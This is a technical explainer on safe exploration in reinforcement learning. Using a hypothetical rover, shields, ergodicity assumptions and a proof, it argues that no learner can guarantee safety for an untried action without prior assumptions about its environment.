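# Why guaranteed safe exploration of unknown dynamics requires prior assumptions

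## Safety while the dynamics are still unknown

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A bad choice does no lasting harm in a simulator, but it may destroy a physical machine. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody will accept a robot that learns fast because it keeps crashing.

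Safe exploration is the problem of gathering experience without doing harm. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare it to learning to fly a radio-controlled helicopter. A novice lifts the helicopter barely off the ground, puts it down again, and tries the steering only at heights from which it would land safely if its motor stopped. The novice knows before the first flight that a short drop does little damage.

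A learner that assumes nothing about how its environment works cannot guarantee the safety of an action it has never tried. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) state in one sentence of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that only external knowledge can keep exploration out of undesirable states altogether, and they cite two earlier works for this claim. An exact statement takes longer because "safe", "guarantee" and "assume" each have several meanings in this literature.

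### A rover that has never driven east

A hypothetical rover starts in cell 0 of a row of cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has two actions. "Stay" keeps it where it is, which its designers know is harmless. "East" should move it one cell to the right, but the rover has never tried it. The next cell may be firm ground or a pit that the rover cannot leave.

The usual model for such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (here the numbered cells and the pit), a set of actions, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. That probability doesn't depend on how the rover reached state s. A reward function rewards the learner, in this case for reaching new cells. The transition function is also called the dynamics, which are unknown when the learner has to infer them from experience.

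A history is the sequence of states and actions so far. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, given the history. A learning algorithm can be treated as a single policy, because whatever it has learned by a given moment is a function of the history up to that moment.

The safety constraint specifies a set of unsafe states, and a run is safe if it never enters one. For the rover, the set contains only the pit. Alshiekh and colleagues allow richer rules, such as "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", but they require any violation to be evident within a finite part of the run. Adding a counter to the state turns the valve rule into a set of unsafe states, so the simpler form gives up little generality.

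The model class is the set of environments that the learner's assumptions leave possible. Suppose the rover's class contains two environments, Firm and Pit. With probability 1, "east" from cell 0 leads to cell 1 in Firm and to the pit in Pit, while "stay" has the same safe outcome in both. A safety certificate is a proof that an action or policy keeps the learner safe in every environment in the class. "Stay" therefore has a certificate, but "east" does not. If the learner's assumptions ruled out Pit, "east" would have a certificate too, even though the planet itself would be the same.

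A certificate must also cover what happens after the action, because a harmless cell may be a dead end from which no policy is guaranteed to avoid the pit. The same policy must work in every member of the class. Moldovan and Abbeel illustrate why with two equally likely environments. The learner can return to its starting point in both, but through a different state in each. Setting out is unsafe because the learner does not know which state leads back.

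Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a continuous problem similar to the rover's. A position x changes by the rule x′ = ax + bu + w, where u is the control that the learner chooses, w is random noise, and a and b are unknown numbers. The expected next position, ax + bu, must stay between two boundaries, one on each side of zero. They say that if a and b can be any real numbers, no first action is safe for all of them. This needs a small correction, because their system starts at x = 0, where the control u = 0 gives an expected position of 0 whatever a and b are. Once noise has pushed x away from zero, every control breaks the constraint for some value of a. They therefore assume that the learner knows an interval for a and an interval for b. If these intervals are too wide, no controller is safe for every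 pair of values in them, so a model class helps only if it is small enough.

### Three demands that all go by the name of safety

Papers on safe reinforcement learning often promise quite different things in similar words.

Some methods promise a safe final policy. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) call this safety after convergence in their survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Policies may violate the constraint during training as long as the final one does not. The algorithm in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, learns a danger score for actions, much as other algorithms learn to predict reward. Its converged policies had no violations in any of the test environments, but this result does not cover the policies used before convergence.

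Other guarantees limit violations on average. Each step has a cost, and the expected total cost of a run must stay within a budget. A policy with zero cost in 99 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the remaining run meets a budget of 1. The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds, with high probability, for every policy that the learner executes during training, but it guarantees only an expected cost, which a single run may exceed. A looser version adds up the violations over all episodes (an episode is one run from the starting state). As *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) points out, good episodes then cancel bad ones, so a learner can alternate between the two with a total violation of zero.

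The strictest demand is safety at every step of learning, starting with the first action. Alshiekh and colleagues include this in their definition of safe reinforcement learning, which requires the learner to satisfy the specification during both learning and execution. The claim that guarantees require prior assumptions is about safety during learning.

The rover example shows how much the three guarantees differ. An agency with a hundred rovers could drive them all east, lose some, and draw a map that gives the next rover a perfectly safe final policy. If pits are rare, the losses might even stay within a budget. Neither guarantee helps an agency with only one rover, because neither rules out losing that rover during exploration.

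Penalizing violations in the reward does not guarantee safety either, even for the final policy. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with a strong penalty for violations and no other protection. In one task, which rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, its final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. The agent collected checkpoint rewards often enough to outweigh the crash penalties. Brorholt and colleagues also acknowledge that limiting violations during training competes directly with learning a safe and rewarding final policy, since the agent may have to take risks to find that policy.

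### How certain "safe" is

Sure safety means that no run the environment can produce enters an unsafe state. Almost-sure safety means that the runs that enter one have a total probability of zero. The two are equivalent when there are finitely many states and actions, because a violation happens after a finite number of steps and any finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability. They can differ when quantities are continuous, because an exact wind speed can be possible and still have probability zero.

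High-probability safety allows a small chance of failure, usually written δ, over the whole run. Often no stronger guarantee is possible. Schiffer and Janson note that if the noise is Gaussian, any control has some chance of pushing the position out of bounds, even when the learner knows the dynamics perfectly. They therefore require that the position leave its bounds with probability at most δ over all T steps, and one way to achieve this is to allow each step a failure probability of δ/T. A total of 1% over 1,000 steps allows each step a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. Moldovan and Abbeel let the user set the safety level for much the same reason, since some unlucky sequence of events can always break the system.

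A safety guarantee for unknown dynamics can involve two separate probabilities, the confidence that the model contains the true dynamics and the chance of staying safe if it does. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) treats them separately. It uses sampled transitions to build a set of possible transition probabilities that contains the true ones with a stated confidence. It then requires the chance of satisfying the safety rule to reach a stated threshold even under the worst member of the set.

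An engineer who calls "east" 95% safe may mean that the ground in cell 1 gives way on one crossing in twenty, or that cell 1 is a permanent pit on one planet in twenty. The rover's unknown dynamics are of the second kind, so the 95% figure has to come from somewhere other than the rover's own driving.

### What a shield does

A shield is a component between the learner and its environment that blocks or replaces actions whenever the shield's model cannot show them to be safe. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two arrangements. In one, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. In the other, the learner chooses freely and the shield overrides unsafe choices. In both, the guarantee does not depend on how the learner works internally, so the learner can be opaque.

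To compute the shield, they treat the situation as a game in which the environment may make any move that the model permits. The algorithm finds all the states from which the system can avoid unsafe states forever, and the shield allows an action only if it leads to one of these states whatever the environment does. The shield therefore intervenes before danger is immediate, for example by making a car heading for a cliff brake well before the edge.

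A shield can fail to protect an agent if it looks only a short way ahead. Brorholt and colleagues built a task with two roads of 100 steps, one safe and one that gives more reward but risks slipping into an unsafe state. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes when the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, and in none when it looked 100 steps ahead.

The guarantee is conditional on the model. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) write in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield makes decisions safe "within the assumed model". A shield built on Firm allows the rover to take the action "east". If the planet is in fact Pit, the rover falls, but the theorem about the shield remains true because it covers only environments that fit the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a violation can occur only after the environment has departed from the model, but this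 does little to protect the rover, because the departure and the fall are the same event.

The source of the model therefore matters a good deal. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that practitioners seldom know the dynamics that matter for safety, and that using a single best estimate instead introduces errors that undermine the guarantee. Their method starts from prior data, taken from earlier runs or a simulator. Brorholt and colleagues point out that collecting data first and shielding afterwards does not ensure safety during data collection. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) presents a method that learns the dynamics as it runs, but the method assumes a backup controller, a region in which the system can safely remain, and dynamics that vary smoothly.

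### Soundness and permissiveness

A shield or cautious learner is sound if it never approves a harmful action, and permissive to the extent that it approves harmless ones. Heck and colleagues state strong versions of both properties. Strong safety requires the shield to make every policy safe, and strong permissiveness requires it to leave every safe policy unchanged.

When the permitted probability of reaching a bad state is zero, the classical shield can ensure safety without interfering with any safe policy. For any threshold strictly between zero and one, Heck and colleagues give a five-state MDP with fully known dynamics in which no shield can do both. Suppose the threshold is one half. The first move leads to one of two states with equal probability, and each has a harmless action and a harmful one that leads to the bad state. A policy that chooses the harmful action in only one of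 the two states is within the threshold, but a policy that chooses it in both is certain to reach the bad state. The shield's decision depends only on the state the agent has reached. If it permits the harmful action in both states, it is unsound, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with a policy that was within the threshold.

Unknown dynamics make the tension worse. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as any sound shield can. For each action it blocks, they construct an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability. The real environment may be harmless, so even this shield may block safe actions. With the class {Firm, Pit}, a sound shield blocks "east" even on a planet of solid rock. The rover breaks no rule, but it learns nothing and earns no reward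 because it stays in cell 0 forever.

Brorholt and colleagues encountered this problem with a learner that knows which transitions are possible and estimates their probabilities as intervals, which it updates as it learns. If the estimated risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the application tolerates 20%, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it. The robust shield does not distinguish actions known to be risky from those about which little is known, and in their experiments it could close off large parts of the environment that were in fact safe. This caution did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft task, robust shields tended to keep the agent on the first tolerable route it had found, even where a safer one might have existed. To restore exploration, the researchers let the agent choose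 at random from all actions in 5% of steps, including actions the shield forbids. The safety guarantee does not cover those steps.

Heck and colleagues describe a shield that becomes more permissive with experience and stays sound throughout. It begins by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the choices the agent proposed and adds those that keep the worst case within the threshold. It can check them because it has the complete MDP, so the episodes only need to show which choices the agent would make. The rover's shield would also need the episodes to supply the missing transition, but it blocks the only action that could reveal that transition.

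## Irreversible moves, dead ends and the ergodicity assumption

The rover's pit violates the safety constraint, and the rover can never leave it. In other environments these two properties can come apart.

Some unsafe states are temporary. A rover that breaks its speed limit on a slope can brake and carry on. A dead end is a state that breaks no safety rule itself but from which no policy is guaranteed to avoid breaking one later. For example, a rover on loose sand that is sliding towards the pit may be upright and undamaged but about to fall in, whatever its wheels do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) defines dead ends more narrowly, as states from which every policy must end in failure. A patch of sand from which a good driver escapes half the time is not a dead end under that definition, but it is one for a learner that needs a certificate, because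 no policy guarantees escape.

An irreversible move is a transition after which the learner cannot return to the earlier state. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach. Nothing breaks, but the arm can no longer practise with the object. Other irreversible moves do no harm. A rover that drops off a low ledge onto a wide, sunny plain cannot climb back, but it may have everything it needs there.

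Safety only requires the learner to avoid unsafe states and dead ends. Irreversible moves are a problem because a learner that doesn't know the terrain cannot tell the ledge above the plain from a ledge above the sand before it drops, and it cannot undo the drop afterward.

### Why exploration theory assumes a way back

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) considers a state in which one action is good and the others lead to a state of very low value. A learner without prior knowledge cannot guess which action is good, so it has to visit the state many times to try the others and compare the results. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore consider their results interesting mainly for environments in which every state can be reached from every other.

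The safe-exploration literature calls such an environment ergodic. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, call it communicating and describe it by its diameter, D. For each pair of states, they take the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. D is the largest of these averages. D would be 9 if the rover could drive both ways along a row of ten firm cells, and infinite if one of those cells were a pit.

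Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm UCRL2 bounds regret, the gap between the reward an optimal policy would have earned and the reward the learner earned. In an environment with S states, A actions and diameter D, the regret after T steps is at most 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. If D is infinite, this bound places no limit on regret. No algorithm can remove the dependence on D, because Jaksch and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is an environment of diameter D in which the expected regret is at least 0.015·√(D·S·A·T). Regret depends on D because a learner that tries an inferior action may land in a bad part of the environment and need up to D steps to get out.

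In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) write that a learner judged by its long-run average reward can recover from its "youthful mistakes", since a few poor early steps hardly affect a long average. This holds only if the learner can leave the state its mistake led to. For environments where it may be unable to leave, they use a weaker standard, comparing the learner with what a policy would earn from its worst starting state. The rover's worst starting state is the pit, where every policy earns nothing, so a rover stuck there meets the standard.

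The other usual way to let a learner recover is to reset it. Kearns and Singh mention earlier work by Fiechter, whose learner has a "reset" button that returns it to a starting state at any time. Sharma and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning assumes something similar, because it typically resets the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps. For a robot, they consider one intervention every few hours or days reasonable, which means a reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. A reset gives every state a path back to the start, which is easy to provide in a simulator but would require launching another rover if the first were stuck in a pit.

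Even algorithms advertised as needing no prior knowledge can rely on the learner being able to return to where it started. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, present TUCRL, an algorithm for environments whose diameter is infinite because the problem description includes states that no policy can reach. In a standard taxi simulation, 100 of the 500 states are unreachable, and UCRL2-style learners keep trying to get to them, so their regret grows in proportion to time. TUCRL solves this problem, but it assumes that the learner can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which rules out any pit that the learner could fall into and not escape. Fruit and colleagues note that episodic problems satisfy this assumption because of their resets.

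### What R-max does at the edge of a pit

R-max keeps a model of the environment and always follows the best policy for that model. The model starts with an invented state in which every action earns the maximum reward, and every action the learner has not yet explored leads there. The learner therefore tends to seek out unexplored actions. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that in each stretch of time, R-max either earns a nearly optimal reward or has a good chance of learning something new.

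In the rover's case, "stay" and "east" look equally good at first. Once the rover has stayed put and earned nothing, "east" looks better, so R-max takes it the next time it plans, in both Firm and Pit. In Pit, it then tries every action available at the bottom of the pit, because it hasn't explored those either.

R-max keeps its optimistic guess about where an action leads until it has tried the action a set number of times, so one bad result would not stop it from choosing that action again. With ten states, a planning horizon of ten steps, a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerated error of 0.1, the formula in the proof requires more than 64 billion trials of each action in each state. This is a worst case, and practical versions use far fewer trials, but an agent using this type of algorithm can repeat a trial only if it survives the earlier ones. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat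 and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), which studies agents whose exploration eventually destroys them, says that much of the field "assumes away the problem" by treating only ergodic environments.

### Other meanings of "ergodic"

The word "ergodic" also describes Markov chains and rewards, but neither of those meanings is about being able to return to an earlier state. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) explains how those two meanings are related.

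An MDP combined with a fixed policy gives a Markov chain, a random process over states with no choices left to make. The chain is ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and does not get trapped in a cycle. Firm ground where the rover can drive both ways is ergodic in the safe-exploration sense, because for any two cells, some policy can take the rover from one to the other. But the policy "always stay" gives a chain that is not ergodic, because the rover never leaves its cell. Baumann and colleagues define an "ergodic MDP" as one in which every fixed policy produces a chain with a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. The firm ground does not meet that definition.

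Rewards are ergodic if the average over many agents at one moment equals the average over one agent's lifetime. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, and each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80. However, a robot that always takes the direct route makes only 99 deliveries on average, worth 8,910 points, before someone destroys it. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

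Rewards can be non-ergodic even without a state in which something breaks. In another of their examples, an agent bets all its wealth on a fair coin every round, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Its expected wealth grows by 5% per round, while its most likely wealth shrinks by about 5% per round.

Ergodic rewards do not imply safety either. Baumann and colleagues also define a weaker, asymptotic version of ergodicity, which compares the two averages only in the long run. A robot that always takes the direct route satisfies this version, because every such robot is eventually destroyed, so both averages tend to zero.

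### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel use "ergodic" in the safe-exploration sense. Most physical systems are not ergodic; for example, a crashed helicopter cannot repair itself. They therefore require the learner to follow only policies that preserve its ability to return, with a probability that the user chooses, instead of assuming that the environment is ergodic.

The learner starts with a belief β, which is a probability distribution over possible dynamics P. It leaves a home state s₀ and follows an outbound policy until a random recall time T, when it switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

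E_{P∼β} [ probability under P that the learner gets back to s₀ after time T ] ≥ δ.

The average covers everything the learner is unsure of, including which environment it is in, when the recall comes and how each random transition turns out. δ is the probability of getting home, so a level of .98 allows a 2% chance of never returning. For a helicopter, home is the ground and the recall may come when fuel runs low.

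This definition is stricter than avoiding unsafe states in some cases and looser in others. It forbids the harmless drop onto the plain if home is at the top of the ledge, but permits a rover to break its speed limit on the way out if it can come back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) concludes from its own Mars simulation that neither requirement is enough alone. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework can combine them because it also lets the designer limit the probability of leaving a set of states and actions declared safe.

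### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample to each of three definitions that look more natural than theirs.

A simple list of permitted states and actions cannot always separate safe policies from unsafe ones, because safety also depends on what the policy does next and how often it does it. In their first counterexample, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at level .8 and the other is certain to end in a state it cannot leave. Frequency matters because risk accumulates. If crossing a bridge carries a 1% risk and the user tolerates 5% in total, the policy can cross at most five times.

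The definition requires a single return policy and evaluates it across all the environments at once. Requiring only that a way home probably exists would be too weak. In the two equally likely environments described earlier, a way home certainly exists, but the learner doesn't know which one to take.

Testing safety in an average of the possible environments can make a dangerous move look safe. Suppose that home is at the top of a slope, and a rover at the bottom assigns equal probability to the slope always being climbable and never being climbable. The rover has a 50% chance of being stuck for good, because if its first attempt fails, all later attempts will fail too. In the averaged model, however, each attempt succeeds independently with probability one half, so the chance that ten attempts all fail is only 1 in 1,024, and the rover is sure to get home eventually.

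### A safety test that a computer can run

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether δ-safe policies exist is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Their proof turns 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a journey. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions on a set of true-or-false variables, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies at least one condition in every clause. The way home has one stage per clause. Each stage has three states, one per condition, and the learner can move on from a state only if its condition is true. The learner considers all assignments equally likely. If its policy is to go to the far end and wait there, it has some chance of getting home if and only if the formula has a solution, so checking even this one policy is as hard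 as solving 3SAT.

They avoid the difficulty by computing a number that is never higher than the true probability of return. They use the averaged model after all, but subtract a penalty for uncertainty about each action's effects:

σ(s, a) = Σ_{s′} E_β [ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ],

where p is the average of P under the belief. On the slope, the probability of reaching the top is either 1 or 0, and its average is ½. It falls short of the average by ½ in half of the cases, which contributes −¼. The probability of staying at the bottom contributes another −¼, so every attempt costs ½. If v is the penalized value of being at the bottom and home is worth 1, then v = −½ + ½·1 + ½·v, which gives v = 0. The true probability of getting home is ½, so the estimate errs on the safe side.

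The penalty applies to uncertainty about the dynamics, not to randomness in them. If half of all attempts to climb the slope were known to succeed, P would equal p and the penalty would vanish. The same equation would then give v = 1, which is correct because a rover that keeps trying would eventually get up the slope.

The algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest penalized value from each state. It then looks for the outbound policy that explores most among those whose penalized chance of return is at least δ. Standard methods such as linear programming solve both steps efficiently. Any policy that meets this constraint is δ-safe under the belief, but some δ-safe policies do not meet it.

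The learner recalculates after every step, using the new observations. In the published algorithm, "home" is the state the learner occupies when it replans, so the level δ applies to each plan separately. Moldovan and Abbeel do not prove a bound on the risk accumulated over the whole exploration.

### Grid worlds and a simulated Mars

Their first experiment uses a grid of squares whose heights are whole numbers from 1 to 5. The learner considers all five heights equally likely for each unseen square, independently of the others. It can move to a neighbouring square if that square is at most one level higher, and otherwise it stays where it is. It can descend any cliff, so a single step down can be irreversible. On entering a square, the learner sees the exact heights of all the squares around it.

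An R-max explorer adapted to this world goes wherever it will uncover the most unknown squares and soon gets stuck in a hollow. The safe explorer avoids a descent while it knows of no route back, then makes the same descent later when it has seen more of the map. In one example, a move east is safe with probability .8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the return. The learner does not make the move when the required safety level is 1.0, but does at a lower level, even though it overestimates the risk of failure as 40% instead of 20%.

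In randomly generated grids, adding the safety constraint let the learner explore a larger share of the map. The unconstrained explorers had efficiency guarantees, but these assumed ergodicity, and explorers that got stuck could not see the rest of the map.

The second experiment, also a simulation from 2012, used real height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into squares of 20 by 20 metres. It ran for 15,000 steps. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel based these limits roughly on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover. They measured exploration by the reduction in entropy, a measure of the learner's uncertainty about the heights.

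| Safety level δ | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| .98 | 7,680 | 5.86 s |
| .90 | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
| .70 | 35,975 | 4.57 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 s |

The unconstrained explorer promptly got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious of the three safe explorers learned more than twice as much, and the least cautious learned about eleven times as much. A rover that applied the .98 limit to the averaged model did as badly as the unconstrained explorer, so the problem in the third counterexample also arises in practice. With the limit set to 1.0, safe exploration was impossible.

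These are single figures for one patch of terrain, so they don't show how often a rover at each safety level would get stuck on other patches. They do show that caution need not reduce exploration when an incautious rover would get stuck in a crater. Among the safe explorers, though, those with a higher safety level learned less.

### Where the safety comes from

The simulated rovers begin with a good deal of knowledge. They know the climbing rule, so once they know the heights of two neighbouring places, they know whether they can move between them in each direction. They only have to discover the shape of the ground. They also know that a failed climb leaves them where they were, so some experiments carry no risk.

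The method also uses a prior belief about the terrain heights. In the Mars simulation, this belief comes from orbital images with a resolution of one metre, accurate to about a quarter of a metre. The safety level is a probability under this belief, so if the images were badly wrong, a rover could satisfy the .98 constraint in every calculation and still get stuck on most of its journeys.

The third ingredient is a sensor that measures ground the rover has not yet entered. It shows the neighbouring squares exactly in the grid world, while in the Mars simulation it measures heights with an error that grows with distance. Moldovan and Abbeel write that learning about states and actions before visiting them is critical for safety.

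A camera of this kind would solve the original rover's problem. From cell 0, the rover could see whether cell 1 was firm ground or a pit and rule out one of the two environments without moving. In the grid world, the learner gets nearly all its information about unvisited squares from the sensor, because it treats the heights as independent. Without the sensor, driving across one square would reveal nothing about the height of the next, and the learner would have only its prior.

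## Why no learner can certify an untried action without assumptions

Without a camera, a map or a prior, the rover in cell 0 cannot tell Firm from Pit, which differ only in whether "east" leads to firm ground or to the pit.

Most papers, including the one by Alshiekh and colleagues, state the consequence in a sentence or two. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, since any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster. A short proof turns this intuition into an exact bound.

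### The proof for two planets

The argument has three premises:

1. The learner's model class contains both Firm and Pit.
2. Until the rover drives east, its observations have the same probabilities on both planets.
3. Driving east in Pit violates the safety constraint, and nothing the rover does later cancels the violation.

Any learning algorithm that controls the rover picks action a after history h with some probability π(a | h). The probability of a history is the product of these action probabilities and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of the states that followed. As long as the rover has not yet driven east, both are the same on the two planets. The action probabilities match because the same learner is responding to the same history, and the state probabilities match because the planets differ only in what "east" does from cell 0. Every such history is therefore equally likely in Firm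 and in Pit.

The probability that the rover drives east for the first time at step t is the sum of Pr(h) · π(east | h) over all histories h that reach step t without an "east". This sum is the same on both planets, and so is its total over all t, which is the probability q that the rover ever drives east. In Pit, the rover violates the constraint exactly when it drives east. If the learner is safe there with probability at least 1 − δ, then q ≤ δ, so the rover also drives east with probability at most δ in Firm.

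With δ = 0, the rover never leaves cell 0 on either planet. With δ = 1%, on average at least 9,900 of 10,000 rovers in Firm never leave cell 0. Only new cells give a reward, so a rover's expected reward in Firm is then at most 1% of what it could earn if it knew which planet it was on. More computing power or a better network would not change this, because the proof assumes only that the learner's choices depend on its history.

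The proof also applies if "east" leads to the pit only with probability p. The learner then violates the constraint with probability at least q · p, so q can be at most δ/p. With δ = 1%, the learner may try "east" with probability at most 1% when p = 1, and at most 2% when p = 1/2. If p is no larger than δ, the bound no longer restricts the first trial. But the learner can use a looser bound only if it knows beforehand that the danger is mild, which means that its class leaves out the planet where p = 1.

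Having many untried actions does not help either. If the class contains a planet on which every untried action is harmful, the same reasoning shows that the learner's probability of trying at least one of them is at most δ. With ten untried actions and δ = 1%, the chance that it tries any of the ten is still at most 1%.

Many proofs in learning theory compare two similar environments, but the difficulty in them is usually a shortage of data. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) uses environments with three states. After N samples, a learner that does well in one environment still chooses wrongly in another with a probability of at least ½ · pᴺ, where p is a parameter of the environments. For a permitted error of 5%, 229 samples are too few if p is 0.99, and 2,301 are too few if p is 0.999. For any fixed p, enough samples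 let the learner tell the environments apart, but even a billion samples of "stay" would not show whether the rover's untried action is safe.

### When no action is known to be safe

The rover can at least stay where it is. Suppose instead that it has landed on a collapsing ledge and has to drive off at once in one of k directions. There are k possible worlds, and in world i, direction i leads to firm ground and every other direction leads to the pit.

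Let pᵢ be the probability that the learner picks direction i. The learner fails in world i with probability 1 − pᵢ. The k probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/k. In the corresponding world, the learner fails on its first move with probability at least 1 − 1/k, which is 90% for ten directions.

Picking a direction uniformly at random achieves this bound exactly. A deterministic learner does worse, because it is certain to fail in every world but one. The case k = 2 resembles the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

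Each of the k worlds has a safe direction, so a rover programmed for its world would always survive. But even if the designers have an exact description of each world and lack only the number i, no single policy is safe in all of the worlds.

### Leaving Pit out of the model class

If a learner assumes nothing, its class contains every environment, including Firm and Pit. For example, the negative results in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* concern agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Firm and Pit are both easy to compute, so such an agent cannot rule out either.

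Anyone who rejects the premise that both planets are in the class is therefore making an assumption. It has to be an assumption about the untried action itself. The designers may know the rover's weight, the planet's gravity and the state of every cell from 2 onwards, but if they do not know what lies in cell 1, the class still contains both planets and the bound is unchanged. It makes no difference that Pit may be false, or even improbable, because a certificate has to hold in every environment in the class. (Weighting the environments by probability gives a different kind of guarantee.)

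### Signs that come before the action

Suppose the rover has a seismometer, which registers a tremor on 50% of steps in Firm and 60% of steps in Pit. The rover can now learn something by staying put. Raskin and Sankur (2014) show in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* that if the probability of some event differs by d between two environments, 2 · ln(1/ε)/d² observations are enough to tell them apart with an error of at most ε. For d = 0.1 and ε = 1%, this comes to 922 steps. The rover can stay still for 922 steps and then drive east only if it has counted tremors on fewer than 55% of them. It is then safe in Pit with probability at least 99%. In Firm, it drives east with probability at least 99%, whereas the earlier bound allowed only 1%.

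This does not contradict the proof, because the two planets now differ in what "stay" reveals. But it works only because the class links tremors to pits. If we add a third planet with a pit to the east and tremors on only 50% of steps, that planet differs from Firm only in what "east" does. The bound then applies again, and the rover may drive east in Firm with probability at most 1%.

The same goes for a camera, which can show the rover that cell 1 is firm only if the class contains no planet where a crust of dust over a pit looks like rock. For any sensor, an assumption has to connect the observations with what happens after the action.

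*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) gives a variant of the k-direction problem in which the learner can find out which environment it is in. There are three environments and three guesses, and guess i reaches the target only in environment i. Before guessing, the learner can use two other options, q₁ and q₂, to deduce the environment, so some policy is sure to reach the target.

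### Harm that the learner can undo

The safety bound does not depend on whether the rover can climb out of the pit. A rover that falls in has entered an unsafe state, and climbing out later does not cancel the violation.

If the designers are willing to tolerate violations, recovery lets the rover find the safe direction by trial and error. If someone lifts it out of the pit and puts it back on the ledge after every failure, it can try the k directions in random order, and it fails (k − 1)/2 times on average before it finds the safe one. With ten directions, that is an average of 4.5 falls, after which it never needs to fall again. Plaut and colleagues list recovery as one of three ways around the Heaven or Hell problem, along with prior knowledge and outside help.

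Recovery also depends on an assumption about places the learner has not visited. Driving east is guaranteed safe only if the rover will be able to leave wherever it ends up, and its experience of cell 0 cannot establish that.

### Going slowly, watching for near misses and randomising

Going slowly is safe when the rover's designers know that small movements have small effects. This knowledge rules out planets where the first centimetre of movement breaks a thin crust. If the class contains such a planet, the bound applies even to creeping east by a centimetre, because the rover has never tried that action either. The novice helicopter pilot, who hovers just above the ground, relies on the same kind of knowledge.

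A learner that goes slowly by waiting longer before acting still satisfies the premises, because the proof already covers a rover that waits for a million steps. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) prove a reward-based version of this result, in which an agent that may abstain from an action learns nothing about it by abstaining.

Another suggestion is to watch for near misses. If a wheel slips near the edge of the pit, the rover can back away. The slip would distinguish the two planets before any harm occurs, so the premise that they look the same would no longer hold. But this assumes that the rover can safely reach the place where its wheels slip, and that every pit in the class has a slippery edge. If some pits in the class have sharp edges, a hundred drives without a slip do not rule them out. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept that an agent may detect "close calls" in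 some cases, but they consider it unrealistic to observe the exact probability of a catastrophe.

The argument also covers randomised learners, since π(a | h) can be any probability. A rover can spread its chances of driving east over many steps, but the total still cannot exceed δ. Randomising reduces the worst-case risk on the collapsing ledge from 100% to 1 − 1/k, but it cannot help a learner that must be safe with certainty. Every action such a learner might pick must already be safe in every environment that fits its history, so it could just as well pick one of those actions every time.

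### No-free-lunch theorems and the problem of induction

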